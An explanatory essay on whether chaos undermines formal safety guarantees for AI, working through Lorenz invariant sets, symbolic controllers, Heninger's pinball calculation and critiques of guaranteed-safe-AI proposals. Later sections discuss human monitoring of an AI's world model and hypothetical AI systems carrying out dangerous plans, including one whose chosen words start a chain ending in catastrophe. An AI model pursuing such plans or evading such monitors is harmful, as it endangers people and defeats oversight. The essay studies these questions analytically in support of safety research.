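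Edward Lorenz's 1963 equations are a simplified model of a fluid heated from below:

$$\dot{x} = 10(y-x), \qquad \dot{y} = x(28-z) - y, \qquad \dot{z} = xy - \tfrac83 z.$$

The sign of $x$ gives the direction in which the fluid circulates, and $y$ and $z$ describe its temperature. The system is chaotic. Small differences grow exponentially at an average rate of about 0.9, so an error of 0.001 reaches 10 after roughly ten units of time.

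Let $V = x^2 + y^2 + (z-38)^2$, the squared distance from the point $(0,0,38)$. When we differentiate $V$, the terms in $xy$ and $xyz$ cancel, leaving

$$\dot{V} = -20x^2 - 2y^2 - \tfrac{16}{3}z(z-38).$$

At a distance $R$ of at least 30.4 from that point, the right side is largest when $x = 0$ and $z = 7.6$, where it equals $2(1540.3 - R^2)$. A disturbance of size $D$ adds at most $2RD$, so

$$\dot{V} \le 2(1540.3 - R^2 + RD).$$

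For $R = 40$ this is negative whenever $D$ is below 1.49. The ball of radius 40 is therefore robustly invariant for model errors of up to 1.4, although a much smaller error ruins a forecast within ten units of time.

The proof shows that $z$ never exceeds 78 and that $x$ stays between $-40$ and 40. It doesn't show which way the fluid will be circulating at a given moment, so it can't rule out a harm that depends on the direction. The bounds could also be too loose to prove something true. In simulations $z$ settles below 50, but if the safety limit were 60, the engineer would have to find a tighter set to prove that $z$ stays below it.

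### Listing every possible next state

If nobody can find a suitable $V$, a computer can search a finite model. The finite models of contracting systems discussed earlier relied on the gap between trajectories shrinking between roundings. Zamani, Pola and colleagues (2010) drop that requirement in *Symbolic models for nonlinear control systems without stability assumptions*. They assume only that the gap has a known bound after any given time, even if the bound grows. From each grid point, their model allows a step to every grid point that the real system might be near.

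Their example is a slow vehicle on a ten-by-ten field that must reach a target without hitting obstacles. In 0.3 seconds a gap can grow by a factor of 1.38. With a grid spacing of 0.2 and a precision of 0.2, the model has to include every grid point within $1.38\times0.2 + 0.2 = 0.476$ of the calculated position, in each of three coordinates. That gives 64 to 125 possible next states for each state and input. With about 80,000 states and 49 inputs, the model has hundreds of millions of transitions. A standard algorithm still found a controller that works whichever transitions occur. Zamani and colleagues say the main limitation of the method is the size of such models.

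Without intervention, the number of possible states grows. On the dial whose pointer doubles its angle, each one-degree cell leads to two cells, so after nine steps the pointer could be in any cell. The vehicle's controller avoids this growth by observing the state at each step, so it only has to consider what could happen next.

Real controllers have imperfect sensors. *Feedback Refinement Relations for the Synthesis of Symbolic Controllers* (Reissig, Weber and Rungger, 2015) constructs finite models for controllers that receive only the cell containing the state. As with the heated tank, the model lists every possible next cell. If a sensor could report any of several cells, the controller has to work for each of them.

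They show how easily an engineer can get this wrong. Suppose a sensor can confuse states $b$ and $c$. Input 1 leads from $b$ to the goal and input 0 leads from $c$ to the goal, but input 1 leaves the system in $c$. An engineer might model the sensor error as a random move between $b$ and $c$, after which the controller sees the true state. In this model, a controller that chooses 1 in $b$ and 0 in $c$ succeeds every time. But the real sensor could keep reporting $b$ while the system is in $c$, and the controller would then choose 1 forever.

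For random disturbances, Dalrymple has suggested *interval Markov models*, which give a range for the probability of each transition. The verifier assumes the worst probability in every range. Suppose the chance of leaving the safe cells is between 0.00001 and 0.0001 per step. The verifier must use 0.0001, which gives a risk of up to 9.5% over 1,000 steps, even if the true risk is 1%. Smaller cells narrow the ranges but take more computation. As Dalrymple points out, a bound that is too loose makes the verifier reject the plan, which makes the system less useful but not less safe.

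### Making the system contract

An engineer who can act on the system may be able to change its dynamics. Adding the control $-2x$ to the system with two resting states gives

$$\dot{x} = -x - x^3 + d,$$

which contracts at rate 1. Pushes of up to 0.5 now keep two copies at most 0.5 apart in the long run if only one of them is pushed.

In return, the controller must measure $x$ continually and supply a force of up to 2.4 at the edge of the interval. It must also act quickly, because a delay of more than about 0.6 units of time makes the correction destabilise the system. The system can also no longer store a bit, because it has only one resting state.

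Fast feedback can replace long forecasts. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *You can't predict a game of pinball* gives the example of tokamaks, experimental fusion reactors whose plasma would disperse in milliseconds without high-speed control. The commenter argues that speed, accurate prediction and strong intervention can substitute for one another. Some systems can be stabilised without a sensor. A rigid pendulum will balance upside down if its pivot vibrates up and down fast enough, which is about 32 times a second for a 20-centimetre pendulum whose pivot moves one centimetre either way.

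### Measuring again before errors grow

Fresh measurements can keep a prediction accurate even when errors grow. In the reacting tank, each minute multiplies the gap by up to 1.1 and adds up to 0.001 degrees. If a thermometer is accurate to 0.01 degrees, the gap $k$ minutes after a reading is at most

$$0.01\times1.1^k + 0.001\,\frac{1.1^k-1}{0.1} = 0.02\times1.1^k - 0.01.$$

This bound stays below half a degree for 33 minutes, so a reading every 33 minutes keeps the prediction within half a degree for as long as the thermometer works. A thermometer ten times as accurate extends the interval only to 40 minutes, because the model error remains. The calculation has to use the largest possible growth factor, because with the average one the gap could exceed the limit whenever the system passed through states where differences grow faster.

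Measuring the tank's temperature corrects the model but doesn't cool the tank. Suppose the coolant can lower the temperature by at most 0.2 degrees a minute. Without cooling, an excess of 2 degrees grows by 0.2 degrees a minute, so beyond about 2 degrees the operator can't bring the temperature back down. To allow for the model error, the controller must keep the excess below 1.99 degrees. The states below that limit form a robustly invariant set as long as the controller responds in time.

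AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) makes a similar point about the weather. People can influence it somewhat, for example by seeding clouds, but to control it they would have to adjust their actions daily as the uncertainties grew.

### The pinball calculation

One objection to guaranteed safe AI is that chaos makes an accurate enough world model impossible, even in principle. *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023) gives the clearest calculation behind such worries, though it is about the limits of intelligence in general.

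Heninger imagines a ball bouncing without friction between three round disks of radius $R = 2$ cm, at least $L = 5$ cm apart. If the ball's path passes a distance $b$ from a disk's centre, the ball strikes the disk at an angle $\theta$ given by $b = R\sin\theta$. Two balls whose paths differ by a tiny amount $db$ leave in directions that differ by

$$2\,d\theta = \frac{2\,db}{R\cos\theta} \ge \frac{2\,db}{R}.$$

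By the time they reach the next disk, they are at least $2L\,db/R = 5\,db$ apart. Twelve bounces multiply the difference by $5^{12}$, or about 244 million, so a difference the width of an atom grows to 2.4 centimetres. One ball could then hit the middle of a disk that the other misses. Since quantum mechanics prevents anyone from preparing the ball much more precisely than the width of an atom, Heninger concludes that no intelligence could predict more than 12 bounces.

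The calculation is sound, but it assumes that nobody touches the ball. Heninger notes that professional players catch the ball with the flippers and aim it at ramps where its path is predictable. The commenter who mentioned tokamaks replies that this refutes any claim of a limit on skill, because good players can score highly without predicting a long series of bounces.

The same is true of safety proofs. A verifier could prove that a ball under glass never leaves the table, and would not need to predict any bounces to do so. Nobody could prove that an untouched ball will miss a particular disk on its twentieth bounce.

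### Including the uncertainty

One of Dalrymple and colleagues' three replies to the chaos objection is that the world model should include its own uncertainty, so that the strength of the guarantee depends on the model's reliability. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, a plan proved safe in the model for $n$ steps is safe in reality with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$.

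| Steps | $\varepsilon = 0.001$ | $\varepsilon = 0.00001$ |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.905 | 0.999 |
| 1,000 | 0.368 | 0.990 |
| 10,000 | 0.00005 | 0.905 |

A model that is right 99.9% of the time guarantees only a 37% chance of safety over 1,000 steps, or just under 17 hours at one step a minute. Guaranteeing a 99% chance of safety over a year at the same rate would require an $\varepsilon$ of about two in a hundred million.

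The true chance of safety may be much higher, since many errors are harmless. But the formula also requires $\varepsilon$ to hold at each step *given that the model has been right so far*. If exactly one error occurs, at a random step out of 1,000, the chance of an error at any particular step is 0.001, but the chance of no errors in all 1,000 steps is zero.

The value of $\varepsilon$ also depends on what counts as an error. A model that predicts an exact temperature is wrong at almost every step, so its $\varepsilon$ is close to 1, while a model that predicts a range is wrong only when the real temperature falls outside it. Wider ranges reduce $\varepsilon$ but make safety harder to prove, and in a chaotic system they may soon cover every state the system could reach. The reply works if all those states are safe, as in the Lorenz example with a limit of 80 on $z$.

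Dalrymple and colleagues also want people to be able to monitor the world model while the AI system runs. If a monitor caught 99 of every 100 errors in time to switch to a safe backup, $\varepsilon$ would in effect fall from 0.001 to 0.00001, and the guarantee over 1,000 steps would rise from 37% to 99%. Verifying the plan again every 100 steps would not help on its own, because ten periods guaranteed at 90.5% each still give only 37% overall.

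When a system involves people, knowing the limits of their behaviour can be enough for a guarantee. If nobody near a robot arm moves faster than 2 metres a second and the arm takes half a second to stop, it can stop in time by braking whenever someone comes within a metre of its reach. Proving this doesn't require predicting where the person will go. There is no comparable limit on what someone might do after reading a persuasive message. According to AI Impacts, chaos in neurons typically makes their detailed activity unpredictable in less than a second, although some behaviour may remain statistically predictable. Worden (2026) argues that a reliable AI system must share with its users an understanding of the physical, mental and social worlds. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that models of social phenomena will be less rigorous than models of machines.

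### Do dangerous plans need predictability too?

They also reply that the most worrying scenarios involve an AI system that reliably carries out complicated plans. If the world is predictable enough for such plans, they argue, it should be possible to build a sufficiently accurate world model.

Chaos would make some AI plans impossible to rely on. In one scenario that AI Impacts considers, an AI system says something to one person that changes their tone of voice with the next, which starts a long chain of events that ends in catastrophe.

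A planner can choose what it has to predict. In the discussion of *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, a commenter compares this to a pinball player who keeps the ball away from the chaotic parts of the table. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* adds that arguments from chaos tend to prove too much, because they would also show that humans cannot plan. A world model has to cover every effect relevant to safety, whereas a dangerous AI system needs only one plan that works, perhaps with frequent corrections, and accidents can happen without any successful plan.

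Part of the reply still holds, because the verifier can also be selective. It can reject any plan whose results it cannot bound, so it does not have to predict the results of every possible plan. One of the researchers criticised in Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* similarly argues in a response that engineers can design software to be verifiable, even though nobody can verify every possible program. We do not yet know how much useful work would pass such a test.

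### Every method makes assumptions

Any method of making AI safe depends on beliefs about the world. A world model at least makes those beliefs explicit, and so easier to check, but they can still be false. Rowhammer violated the digital model of computer memory, which was also explicit.

Hatfield-Dodds (2024) objects in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that somebody must still show that a world model matches reality, and would rather spend the time working out directly what could go wrong. The two approaches overlap, since an engineer has to think about what could go wrong to know what the model must include.

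Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*, argues that the best we can expect is guarantees about rough approximations over short periods. Engineers formally verified software on the lander that took NASA's Perseverance rover to Mars in 2021, but this proved nothing about the landing itself. According to an analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk of failure in Mars missions. Dickson also doubts that anyone could collect enough data to start a detailed simulation. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

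Dickson is right about predictions of that kind. But the Lorenz proof holds for all time and for every start inside the ball, so guarantees do not generally require a short duration or exact starting data. A defender in the comments argues that the proposals do not require simulating a virus in a human body, because a narrower guarantee, that a DNA synthesiser cannot make certain pathogens, would already be useful. A verifier could prove this from the machine's design and a list of forbidden sequences. The proof would not cover a dangerous sequence missing from the list.
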